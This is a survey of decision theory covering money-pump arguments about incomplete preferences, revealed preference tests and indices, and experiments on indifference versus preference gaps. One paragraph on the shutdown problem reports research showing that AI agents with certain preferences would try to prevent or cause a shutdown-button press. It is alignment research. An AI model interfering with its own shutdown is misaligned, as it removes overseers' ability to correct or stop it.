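Gustafsson still thinks that the agent makes a mistake, and locates it in the first choice:

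1. Going on and then taking A− is irrational as a sequence.
2. If her beliefs and preferences are rational, a sequence of choices can be irrational only if one of the choices is.
3. Taking A− is not irrational once A is gone, because she doesn't prefer B. This follows from decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options she can still reach matter to what she should do now.
4. So if she goes on and takes A−, the mistake is going on.
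5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what she in fact does later.
6. So going on is a mistake even if she then takes B.

The resulting rule of precaution is that she should stop if going on leads to a choice between a worse version of what she could have now and something no better than that version. Following the rule protects her in this case, since she keeps A.

### The Precaution Money Pump

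Gustafsson then designs a longer series in which the rule itself makes the agent pay. She starts with A and faces up to four choices:

| Choice | She can take | Or she can | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Go on to choice 2 | She must take A− |
| 2 | A−− | Go on to choice 3 | She may do either |
| 3 | B | Go on to choice 4 | She must take B |
| 4 | B− | Keep A | She may do either |

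Working backwards, we start at choice 4, where she has a gap between B− and A and so may take either. At choice 3, going on could therefore leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and the other possible outcome, A, is no better than B−. Precaution requires her to take B. Choice 2 is then between A−− and B, and she may take either. At choice 1, going on could leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and the other possible outcome, B, is no better than A−−. Precaution therefore requires her to take A−. She has paid a fee, although she could have kept A by refusing every trade.

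Unlike the simplest test, this series leaves her no acceptable way to avoid the fee. If small differences in money don't close the gaps in her preferences, the exploiter can also repeat the series and collect a large sum at the start.

Like the coffee example, the argument relies on unexploitability and "no luck". It also relies on the symmetry of gaps and the six steps above. Precaution and separability are the easiest premises to resist. If the agent always breaks ties in favour of whichever option has cost her no fee, and knows that she does, she can go on at choice 3 without any risk of ending up with B−.

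Gustafsson replies that his argument for precaution doesn't depend on what the agent believes about her later choices, so it should be equally plausible if she is certain of them. But then it has the odd consequence that she is allowed to choose B over A if someone offers her both at once, yet isn't allowed to go on to a later choice at which she knows she will take B.

Step 2 is also open to doubt. Rabinowicz suggested a case in which the agent is highly confident that she will take B but then takes A−. It seems more natural to blame her false prediction than to call either choice irrational. Gustafsson objects that if neither choice is irrational, the ban on the sequence never requires her to do anything differently. That is true, but someone who reasonably mispredicts her own behaviour may have been unlucky rather than irrational.

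### Remembering what one turned down

Some writers on artificial intelligence have treated the conclusion of such arguments as a theorem. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) summarises the usual claim that a system either maximises some utility function or throws away resources. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no such "coherence theorem" exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented numerically, but they don't concern losses. The complete class theorem does concern policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments do connect gaps in preferences with losses, but they need premises that someone can reject.

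Thornley rejects the assumption that the agent will ignore the options she has passed up. The agent could follow a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one she previously turned down. In the four-choice series, she may go on at choice 1 because the policy stops her from taking A−− at choice 2, which is worse than the A− she has just refused. If she goes on past choice 3, the policy rules out B−, which is worse than B. She ends up with A or B and pays nothing.

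The policy never makes her choose against a strict preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she looks ahead. Suppose it rules out X because she turned down a better option, D. By transitivity, any option worse than X is also worse than D, so the policy rules that option out too. If the policy ruled out every remaining option, she would have foreseen this and not gone on.

The same policy is much less attractive for the coffee drinker. If she refuses to pay ten cents for A and then refuses B, the policy stops her from taking C, because she prefers B to C. She keeps A for free, but only by turning down C when she prefers it. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid paying without turning down an option it prefers.

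### Following a plan

Another way to avoid exploitation is resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan chosen earlier. Gustafsson finds six versions of it in the literature and rejects them all:

| Version | After adopting a plan, the agent… | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | follows it even if she prefers to deviate | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
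| Revision | changes her preferences so that she wants to follow it | If she has to change her preferences to escape, the original ones were irrational |
| Constraint | can no longer deviate | This takes away options that she has in the original problem |
| Second-order | has a further preference for being steadfast | Her overall preferences should already include it |
| Fine-grained | counts sticking to the plan as part of the outcome | Having once made a plan is no reason to care about it now |
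| Conservative | follows it unless she prefers to deviate | If she has no preference, deviating is not irrational |

Only the last version matters for gaps. Gustafsson grants that it would block his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality does. At choice 4, the agent's only reason to avoid B− is that she could have had B earlier. B is no longer available, and he considers the lost chance to get it a sunk cost.

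This is a reasonable objection to anyone who claims that taking B− at choice 4 is irrational. But Thornley is asking what a capable artificial agent would do, and such an agent could follow the policy whether or not rationality requires it. Gustafsson would still say that the agent should have stopped at choice 1, because of the rule of precaution. So the disagreement is again about whether an agent that knows it won't take the worse option must still act as if it might.

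### Dynamic strong maximality

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this kind of policy into a general decision rule called dynamic strong maximality, which extends Bradley's strong maximality. At each choice, the agent may follow any plan that strong maximality now permits, unless that plan was worse at an earlier point than another of the plans now permitted.

At the start of the four-choice series, the agent's possible results are A−, A−−, B, B− and A. Only A and B are unbeaten, so she plans for one of them and refuses the first two offers. At choice 3 she can take B or go on. If she goes on, strong maximality alone would permit B− at choice 4, but the memory condition rules it out because she could have taken B earlier.

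Petersen distinguishes two ways in which an agent can fail. Her preferences may compel her to accept a sure loss, or they may merely allow her to accept one or to pass up a sure gain. He proves the following results for preferences that are Suzumura consistent:

| How the agent plans | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer alone, using strong maximality | No uncertainty | Her preferences never compel a sure loss |
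| Chooses the best-looking plan afresh each time, using the dynamic rule | No uncertainty | Acceptable plans stay acceptable, and she reaches only strongly maximal results |
| The same | The probability of an event doesn't depend on her plans for afterwards | Acceptable plans stay acceptable |
| Works backwards, using strong maximality without memory | No uncertainty | She may still accept a loss or miss a gain |
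| Works backwards, using the dynamic rule | No uncertainty | She reaches a strongly maximal result |
| The same | Uncertainty, even if probabilities depend on her later plans | Her choices stay consistent with her earlier judgement of the plans |

Working backwards is awkward when the agent's preferences have gaps, because the agent may not be able to predict which of several permissible options it will choose later. Petersen uses Rabinowicz's method of splitting the problem into cases, assuming that a different permissible option is chosen in each, and comparing the solutions. An agent also avoids losses if it commits at the start to a plan that is acceptable then and always follows it.

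These results are consistent with the Precaution Money Pump. The agent's preferences require her to take A− at choice 1, where A and B are still available, only if she also accepts the rule of precaution. Petersen shows that she can avoid losses by following a different rule, so it remains open whether rationality requires precaution.

### Whether the gaps survive

Even if an agent with gaps in her preferences can avoid losses, she may come to behave as if her preferences were complete. Wentworth and Lorell argue that she has an incentive to complete them. Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either topping. They may refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, although the two swaps together would leave both friends better off.

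The same thing can happen with the careers. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start with A− or B, and then receives one offer, equally likely to be A or B. If she accepts a swap only when it is better on both weightings, she swaps A− for A but refuses to swap A− for B or B for A. She ends up with A− with probability 0.25, A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.5.

If she commits in advance to the complete ranking A ≻ B ≻ A−, she will swap A− for B and B for A, and end up with A or B with equal probability. Her chance of getting B is the same as before, but she never ends up with A−. Her expected total rises from 4.85 to 5 with the first weights and from 4.9 to 5 with the second.

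The agent may need to randomise her commitment to keep her chance of B unchanged. If the offer is twice as likely to be A as B, always swapping B for A would lower her chance of B. Committing to that swap with probability one half keeps her chance of B at 0.5 and again moves all the probability from A− to A. Wentworth and Lorell show that an agent can make a similar improvement whenever she prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. They conclude that gaps of this kind are unstable, because an agent who can commit will want to remove them.

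They present this as an informal argument and acknowledge several difficulties. The agent is short-sighted when she trades but far-sighted when she makes commitments. If she plans ahead while trading, the value of holding an option depends on what she can later exchange it for and may change over time. And if two subagents who each have a veto disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find a commitment that both accept.

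Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rule, which an agent with gaps in her preferences doesn't have to use. She can compare whole plans, and the plan of swapping A− for B and B for A beats the veto under either weighting. Another plan also beats the veto in one respect. She could accept either A or B if she has A−, and never give up B. She would then end up with B with probability 0.75 and A with probability 0.25, for expected totals of 4.5 and 5.5. Neither of these two plans beats the other, so she may follow either.

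Each plan looks like the behaviour of someone with complete preferences. Under the first plan she acts as if A ≻ B ≻ A−, and under the second as if B ≻ A ≻ A−. In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth argues that dynamic strong maximality therefore just completes the agent's preferences at the start. We may be unable to predict which plan she will choose, but once she has chosen, she acts as if she had the corresponding ranking.

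Petersen answers that choosing one permissible plan doesn't make the other impermissible. He likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. If an agent chooses B from {A, A+, B} today, she may choose A+ from the same menu tomorrow.

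Petersen is right about her preferences, and Wentworth is right that one run of choices may not reveal them. Any unbeaten result in the four-choice series fits some complete ranking. To find a difference in behaviour, an observer would have to watch her face the series again, or see how she chooses when someone slightly improves one of the options.

This defence assumes that the agent knows which choices she may face, or at least regards them as possible. Petersen finds that if she discovers new choices, the dynamic rule can restrict her in ways her preferences alone would not. Suppose she chooses B over A, thinking that this settles the matter, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap B for A−. She has a gap between B and A−, but the rule requires her to keep B because she could have had A, just as if she preferred B to A−.

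He proves two limits on this effect, but only for decision trees without chance events. The effect doesn't occur if the newly discovered choices contain no new outcomes, and some freedom remains even if they do. Suppose preferences are transitive and the outcomes fall into classes, with no gaps within a class and a gap between any two outcomes from different classes. The agent may then always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. In the career example, the versions of A form one class and the versions of B another, so she may still choose freely between A and B however many worse versions she meets along the way.

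### Gaps between shorter and longer operation

The dispute matters to people who want to build artificial agents that accept being switched off. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that, under assumptions including transitivity and backward induction, an agent that prefers what it expects if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. He therefore proposes giving the agent gaps between courses of events in which it runs for different lengths of time, so that it has no reason to make either more likely. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable agent might close these gaps and regain a reason to interfere with the button. Petersen replies that the proposal needs an agent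 that doesn't mind shifting probability between shutdown times, and that his rule preserves this, although further conditions are needed to make the agent leave the button alone. Thornley and colleagues and Goldstein and Robinson continued research on such agents in 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the technical solutions so far impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse, and that the case for accepting this loss needs more evidence that dangerous agents would resist shutdown. He also questions whether an agent must lack a preference for continuing in order to stop when asked, since his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to.

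## Recovering an ordering from observed choices

So far the modeller has known the agent's ordering and asked what the agent may choose. Economists usually know instead what people bought and at what prices, and want to find a ranking that would explain those purchases.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to recover preferences from choices without mentioning minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his plan to "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". If a shopper buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y, she reveals a preference for x over y. His weak axiom of revealed preference requires that she never also reveal a preference for y over x.

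Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, describe what happened next. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the ban from pairs to chains of any length. He showed that this strong axiom captures everything that utility maximisation implies about demand. The extension matters once there are three goods:

| Prices | Cost of a = (3, 1, 2) | Cost of b = (2, 3, 1) | Cost of c = (1, 2, 3) | Purchase |
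|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 4) | 13 | 12 | 17 | a |
| (4, 1, 2) | 17 | 13 | 12 | b |
| (2, 4, 1) | 12 | 17 | 13 | c |

The shopper reveals a preference for a over b, b over c and c over a. No two purchases contradict each other, so the weak axiom holds, but the three together form a cycle.

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the observer knows what the shopper would buy at all possible prices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out what an observer can infer from a finite list of purchases.

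### Afriat's theorem

On occasion t, the shopper faces prices pᵗ and buys the bundle xᵗ. Any bundle x would cost pᵗ·x at those prices. She reveals that xᵗ is at least as good as y if pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·y, and strictly better if pᵗ·xᵗ > pᵗ·y. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, as Hal Varian later named it, forbids any chain of purchases in which each is revealed at least as good as the next and the last is revealed strictly better than the first. In effect, it requires the revealed preferences to be Suzumura consistent. Unlike the strong axiom, it lets a shopper buy different bundles at the same prices on different days, as someone indifferent between two brands might.

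A cheaper bundle counts as strictly worse because of local non-satiation, the assumption that every bundle has a better one close to it. If y costs less than xᵗ, the shopper could have afforded something slightly better than y. Without some such assumption, no purchases could contradict the theory, because the observer could always say that the shopper was indifferent between all bundles.

Afriat's theorem, as stated by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, says that these conditions are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

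1. Some complete, transitive and locally non-satiated preference relation explains the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
3. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗpᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for all occasions s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains the purchases.

Linear programming can quickly find the numbers in the third condition or show that there are none. Roughly, uᵗ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λᵗ is the utility of an extra euro at that time. The observer then defines the utility of any bundle x as the smallest of the values uᵗ + λᵗpᵗ·(x − xᵗ) over all occasions t. The inequalities guarantee that each purchased bundle xˢ gets exactly uˢ. Any bundle that cost no more than xˢ on occasion s gets at most uˢ, because its value for t = s is at most uˢ.

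Suppose a shopper buys (2, 1) at prices (1, 2), and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase costs 4 and the other bundle would have cost 5, so the generalised axiom holds. Setting both utilities to 4 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and the procedure gives

u(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂).

But the function x₁ × x₂ explains the same purchases, and the two functions rank other bundles differently. The first ranks (0, 5) above (1, 1), with values of 5 and 3, while the second ranks them the other way round, with values of 0 and 1. Consistent purchases show that some ordering fits, but they rarely determine which one. Since the first and fourth conditions are equivalent, the purchases also cannot show that the shopper's preferences are discontinuous or that no concave function represents them.

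### When the observer sees every menu

Outside shops, an observer may be able to offer any menu. For choice functions, the weak axiom requires that if the agent might choose X from one menu containing Y, and might choose Y from a second menu containing X, then she might also choose X from the second menu. Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that the weak axiom is equivalent to alpha and beta together.

Alpha and beta together imply the weak axiom. Since the agent might choose X from the first menu and Y from the second, alpha implies that she might choose either from {X, Y}. Beta then implies that she might choose X from the second menu, since she might choose Y from it. The weak axiom also implies alpha and beta. Suppose she might choose X from a large menu, and some of its options, including X, form a smaller menu. She might choose something from the smaller menu, say Y. Since Y was also on the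 large menu, the weak axiom implies that she might choose X from the smaller menu, which is alpha. The proof of beta is similar.

Like alpha and beta, the weak axiom therefore guarantees that a complete and transitive ranking explains the choices. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone 2023) attributes this result to Kenneth Arrow and Sen. Longer chains don't need a separate test. If an agent chose a over b, b over c and c over a, she would still have to choose something from {a, b, c}. If she chose a, alpha implies that she might also choose a from {a, c}, but she chose c from that pair. The same argument rules out b and c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* states that menus of up to three options are enough to make the weak and strong axioms equivalent. A shopper's budget never offers just three bundles, so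 an observer using market data has to check the chains.

Schenone also separates two ways the weak axiom can fail. A traveller picks Amsterdam over Brussels, but might choose either option when offered Korea and one of these cities. From all three, she might choose Amsterdam or Korea, which follows from her pairwise choices, but those choices are not transitive. Offered two fruits, a buyer always picks apples over anything else and anything else over dates, but from the full selection he might take apples or dates. His pairwise choices are transitive but do not predict what he takes from a larger menu. The guest who politely leaves the last apple violates the axiom in the same way as the fruit buyer.

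### How inconsistent is an inconsistent shopper?

Now suppose the shopper swaps her purchases, an example from Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*. The table shows what each bundle costs:

| Prices | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | (1, 2) |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 5 | (2, 1) |

She reveals a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which violates both the weak and the generalised axiom. But people make mistakes and records contain errors, so an observer usually wants to know how serious a violation is.

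To calculate Afriat's efficiency index, the observer leaves out comparisons that are too close, counting only bundles that would have cost no more than a threshold, set at a share e of what the shopper spent on each occasion. The index is the largest e for which the purchases satisfy the generalised axiom (strictly, the upper limit of such values). Here, if e is above 0.8, the other bundle costs less than the threshold on both occasions and the contradiction remains. At 0.8 it costs exactly the threshold of 4, so the shopper reveals only that each bundle is at least as good as the other. She could be indifferent between them, which is consistent with the axiom, so the index is 0.8.

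The index measures wasted spending. If the shopper's utility function ranks (1, 2) at least as high as (2, 1), she could have done at least as well on the second occasion by spending 4 instead of 5. If it ranks (2, 1) higher, she could have done better on the first occasion with the same saving. So whatever her utility function, she wasted at least 20 per cent of her money on at least one occasion. With the function min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂), the waste is exactly 20 per cent on both. Lanier and colleagues report the wasted share, 0.2, as the index, but other papers may use a different convention.

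The money-pump cost measures how much a trader could make from the shopper. On the first occasion, the trader sells her (1, 2) for 5 and buys (2, 1) for 4. On the second, he sells her (2, 1) for 5 and buys another (1, 2) for 4. His stock is unchanged, and he has made 2 of the 10 she spent. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe an index by Federico Echenique and colleagues that averages this share over all the cycles in the data. There is only one cycle here, so the index is 0.2.

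The two measures can disagree. Suppose a shopper spends 100 on each of two occasions, and the bundle bought on the other occasion would have cost 99 on the first and 60 on the second. Afriat's index is 0.99, because it depends only on the closest comparison in the cycle, and ignoring that one is enough to break the cycle. The money pump adds up the differences from every comparison in the cycle, so the trader makes 1 + 40 = 41 out of 200, or about 20 per cent.

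The Houtman–Maks index uses the largest set of purchases that are consistent with one another. In the original example, that set contains one of the two purchases. The minimum cost index, proposed by Mark Dean and Daniel Martin, uses the cheapest set of comparisons that the observer could delete to break every cycle. In the example, the observer would delete one comparison, at a cost of 1.

### Money pumps and optimal transport

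Lanier and colleagues consider a trader who can rearrange all of a shopper's purchases at once. He supplies each bundle when she wants it, but buys the same bundles in whatever order is cheapest. Finding this order is an optimal transport problem, like matching bakeries to cafés to minimise the total delivery cost. In the example, the original matching of bundles to prices costs 10 and the reverse matching costs 8, so the "total money pump" is 2.

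They prove that this amount equals the smallest possible waste by a shopper who is trying to maximise utility minus spending. Suppose the bundles (1, 2) and (2, 1) have utilities u₁ and u₂, measured in money. Buying the other bundle would have left her better off by u₂ − u₁ + 1 on the first occasion and by u₁ − u₂ + 1 on the second. These add up to 2 whatever the utilities are, so she wasted at least 2 in total. The total money pump also equals the least a shopper can have overspent if she is trying to maximise the sum of her utilities across all occasions.

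Both models are more demanding than the generalised axiom. Someone who buys one bottle of wine when it costs 1 and two bottles when it costs 2 satisfies the axiom, since she could not have afforded two bottles on her first budget. But a trader could buy two bottles at the low price and one at the high price, paying 4 in total, and sell them to her for the 5 she spent, making a profit of 1. If she had more money to spend the second time, it would be odd to call her irrational. The total money pump is therefore a good measure of inconsistency only if changes in income have little effect on what she buys.

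The method can also recover preferences from mistaken choices. Suppose the shopper in the two-budget example remembers old prices, and thinks they are (2, 1) when they are (1, 2) and vice versa. She sensibly buys more of the good she thinks is cheaper. Lanier and colleagues show that the function that minimises wasted utility converges to her true utility function as the data grow, provided the prices she has in mind follow the same distribution as the real ones. This holds when she uses outdated prices and the distribution is stable. The result also requires some further conditions, most importantly that she makes no other kind of mistake.

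### What consistent choices leave open

Passing the test may mean very little. A single purchase always satisfies the generalised axiom. Any number of purchases also satisfy it if each new budget includes everything the shopper could afford before and more, because she then never has the chance to contradict herself.

Even when budgets cross, the test can be easy to pass. Suppose a consumer has 5 to spend at prices (1, 2) and again at prices (2, 1), and each time picks a random point on the budget line. She violates the axiom only if each purchase was also affordable on the other occasion. One third of each line lies inside the other budget, so the probability of a violation is 1/9. Economists call this probability the power of the test, a measure due to Stephen Bronars. With two goods and two budgets, the power cannot exceed one quarter, whatever the prices.

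Demuynck and Hjertstrand therefore recommend measuring a theory's "predictive success", which is the share of real people who pass minus the share of random choosers who would. If 95 per cent of people pass on these two budgets, the predictive success is only 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06.

Consistency also doesn't show that preferences satisfy any further axioms. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2025) describes a consumer who prefers wine today to socks today, socks tomorrow to wine in two days, and socks in two days to wine tomorrow. These choices contain no cycle, so checking them alone would reveal no inconsistency. But if delaying two rewards by the same number of days never changes how she ranks them, she also prefers wine to socks when both arrive tomorrow and when both arrive in two days. Her preferences then form a cycle, because she prefers wine tomorrow to socks tomorrow,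 socks tomorrow to wine in two days, wine in two days to socks in two days, and socks in two days to wine tomorrow.

A choice between X and Y cannot show whether the agent is indifferent between them or unable to compare them. Schenone points out that if she has to choose one, an observer who infers X ≽ Y from her choice of X will always end up with a complete relation. Her choice of X also does not show that she strictly prefers it. Caradonna and Chambers note that the observer needs an assumption about indifference, for example that he has seen every option the agent would have been content with. Even if he knows that she would be content with either X or Y, he needs further choices to find out whether she is indifferent or unable to compare them.

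Gaps can also produce the purchases in the two-budget example. Suppose the shopper values a bundle at w × x₁ + (1 − w) × x₂, but is undecided among all values of w from 0.2 to 0.8. Then there is no affordable bundle she prefers to any bundle on either budget line, so she can buy (1, 2) and later (2, 1) without choosing something she considers worse than an alternative. Afriat's index therefore doesn't show that one of these choices wasted 20 per cent of her money. She did pay 2 more for both bundles together than she had to, but she could have avoided that only by planning the purchases together.

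All these tests pool choices from different times, so they assume that preferences stayed the same. Suppose the shopper's utility function was x₁ × x₂⁴ on the first occasion and x₁⁴ × x₂ on the second. She would then spend four fifths of her budget on good 2 the first time and four fifths on good 1 the next. These are exactly the purchases in the example, but with no waste. The observer cannot tell from two purchases whether her tastes changed or she made a mistake, so a model of preference change would need other evidence.

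Pooling different people's choices causes the same problem. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that household data often contradict the model of a household as a single agent, and that economists have turned to models in which each member has their own preferences. Two partners who take turns shopping could easily produce inconsistent data even if each partner's own choices are consistent.

### Separating beliefs from tastes

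When outcomes depend on chance, choices reflect both what the agent wants and what she believes, and the observer may be unable to separate the two. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states, which we can call rain and dry weather. A claim to one unit of consumption in rain costs 2, and a claim to one unit in dry weather costs 1. An agent with 2 to spend buys one unit for rain, although she could have bought two units for dry weather.

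This satisfies the generalised axiom, like any single purchase. But if she agrees that the states are equally likely and cares only about how much she consumes, it is a mistake, since she could have had the same chance of a larger amount. Two other agents could make the purchase without any mistake:

| Agent | Probability of rain | Value of a unit in rain | Value of a unit in dry weather | Probability × value (rain, dry) |
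|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Bea | 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.5, 0.5 |

Ada thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely but needs consumption more when it rains, perhaps because she cannot work then. Her utility is state-dependent. Bea values consumption equally in either weather but thinks rain is more likely. Both value the unit they would get if it rains at 1.5 and the two units they would get if it is dry at 1. They will agree about every other bet on the weather, because only the products in the last column affect their choices.

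More generally, if the agent maximises the sum of P(s) × u(x, s) over states s, the observer can replace P with any other probability function Q that gives every state a positive probability, and multiply the utilities in each state by P(s)/Q(s). Every product stays the same, so every choice does too.

Watching the agents learn doesn't help either. Suppose both see a forecast that is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Ada's probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and Bea's from 0.75 to 0.9. Each now values a unit received if it rains nine times as much as one received if it stays dry, so they still choose alike.

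Savage's theorem derives a probability function from preferences, but the function is unique only if a consequence has the same utility in every state, so the theorem does not avoid the problem. Savage's axioms require only that the agent *rank* consequences the same way in every state, and Ada does, since she prefers more consumption to less whatever the weather. His method would therefore give her a probability of 0.75 for rain, although she believes it is 0.5. To find out that she differs from Bea, the observer needs evidence other than her bets, such as what she says about the weather.

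### Summaries of choices or states of mind

Whether Ada and Bea have the same preferences depends on what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that standard economics "does not address mental processes", and Binmore denies that preferences cause choices. On their view, preferences summarise patterns of choice, so Ada and Bea have the same preferences over bets. The observer would then have nothing more to discover about their preferences.

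Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that a theory can explain choices by bringing many of them under one pattern, without identifying their causes. This answers the objection that a summary of someone's choices cannot explain those choices. Clarke, in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, also defends treating preferences as shorthand for choices, and argues that this does not require accepting the more doubtful doctrines that often accompany it.

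Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, thinks that preferences are an agent's mental comparisons of options in light of everything she considers relevant, and that they explain her choices only together with her beliefs and constraints. He thinks economists already use preferences this way, even if they describe them differently. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, likewise compare preferences to electrons, which scientists take to be real although they cannot observe them directly. On this view, two agents may make the same choices for different reasons.

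The shopper who remembers old prices seems to support Hausman, because an observer who knows only the real prices sees a contradiction in her choices and needs to know her beliefs to remove it. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, holds that such arguments show only that the modeller must take some mental states into account when describing the agent's options. Once the modeller has described the budgets as the shopper saw them, he can still treat her preferences as patterns in her choices. This answers the shopper case well, but it doesn't settle how to describe Ada, whose beliefs affect how she values her options even when she and the modeller agree on what those options are.

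Guala (2019), in *Preferences: neither behavioural nor mental*, rejects both views. He takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causes, just as very different materials can be fragile. This would explain why economists apply the same theory to people and firms without taking a position on what goes on inside either. The Encyclopedia also describes a more relaxed attitude, which Guala, Clarke, Thoma and Vredenburgh share in different forms, that the right treatment of preferences depends on what the economist is trying to do. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, opposes this revival and argues that preferences are not just patterns in choice behaviour.

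Preferences over things that nobody can choose are a useful test of these views. The Encyclopedia's examples are preferring to win a particular lottery prize and preferring one configuration of Paradise to another. The lottery is the easier case for Gul, Pesendorfer and Binmore, because someone could offer the agent the two prizes directly. Since nobody can offer her Paradise, these theorists could deny that she has a preference there, or count her answer to a question as verbal behaviour. But if she answers "the one with the gardens", she is choosing between sentences, and her choice is evidence of a preference about Paradise only if we take her to be reporting what she thinks of it.

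Hausman accepts that such preferences exist, since people can compare things they could never choose. His difficulty is finding evidence for them, because if the agent misjudges her own attitude to Paradise, no choice between the alternatives could correct her. On Guala's dispositional account, we can say what the agent would choose if someone offered her the lottery prizes, but for an impossible choice we would have to look for the disposition elsewhere, such as in whether she would be pleased or disappointed by the news. Thoma's concession about options doesn't help, because the agent doesn't think Paradise is one of her options.

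How much this matters depends on the purpose. An economist who uses Afriat's procedure to predict what people will buy needs only rankings of bundles that someone could buy, and loses nothing by treating them as summaries of choices. Game theorists need rankings of outcomes that no player can simply choose, since the outcome of a game also depends on the other players' moves. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that choices cannot define the payoffs in a game. A modeller who wants to derive beliefs by Savage's method needs the agent to rank even impossible acts, such as getting a good six-egg omelet from a rotten egg. If preferences are only patterns in actual choices, nobody has the complete ranking that Savage's theorem requires.

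## Telling indifference from a gap in experiments

Suppose an experimenter makes someone choose between a £10 bookshop voucher and a £10 cinema voucher, and she takes the bookshop voucher. She may have preferred it, been indifferent between the two, or had no ranking of them at all (a gap). The forced choice can't show which, so an experimenter looking for gaps needs other evidence.

### Adding fifty pence

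Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, argue that choices alone can sometimes separate indifference from a gap. They weaken the weak axiom of revealed preference to fit an agent who may choose any option as long as she prefers nothing else on the menu to it. Roughly, under the weaker axiom, she may choose Y from a menu if, for each option X she may choose from that menu, she may choose Y from some menu containing X.

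If someone is indifferent between two options, she ranks them the same way against any third, so a third option that she prefers to only one of them reveals a gap. The easiest way to make such an option is to improve one of the two slightly, as in the small-improvement argument. Let A and B be the vouchers, and let A+ and B+ be the same vouchers with 50 pence added. If she is indifferent between A and B, she takes A+ over B and B+ over A. If she has a gap, the extra 50 pence may not be enough to make her prefer A+ to B or B+ to A.

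| Choice from A+ and B | Choice from A and B+ | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | B+ | Indifference, a preference worth less than 50 pence, or a gap |
| A+ | A | A preference for A worth at least 50 pence, or a gap |
| B | B+ | A preference for B worth at least 50 pence, or a gap |
| B | A | A gap |

No complete and transitive ranking could produce the pattern in the last row, because it would have to satisfy B ≽ A+ ≻ A ≽ B+ ≻ B.

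The test misses many gaps. Someone with a gap who settles each choice by a mental coin toss shows the last pattern only a quarter of the time, and someone who always settles them in favour of books never shows it. Errors can also produce the pattern where there is no gap. If a person clearly prefers A but presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, she shows the pattern in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent of cases. Changing tastes are even harder to tell from a gap. If a person strongly prefers books on half of all occasions and films on the other half, she shows the pattern a quarter of the time, as often as the coin tosser.

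The size of the sweetening matters too. Someone who is indifferent between the vouchers may not notice an extra penny, while a large enough bonus will make most people prefer the improved voucher even if there was a gap before. It is therefore better to test several sizes, which also shows how wide the gap is. But if no third option compares differently with A and B, a gap between them leads to the same choices as a tie. Eliaz and Ok exclude such gaps by assumption. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this assumption places no further restriction on the choices their theory can explain.

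*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2006 experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer that used sweetening. A subject could commit to either a lottery or a sum of cash and receive a small bonus, or she could keep the choice between the two open for a week without the bonus. Someone who already knew that she preferred one, or that she was indifferent, would do better to commit and take the bonus, but some subjects gave it up. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this reveals a gap only if we assume that gaps are linked to a desire for flexibility. A subject might also keep the choice open because she expects her taste to change within the week.

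### Skipping the question

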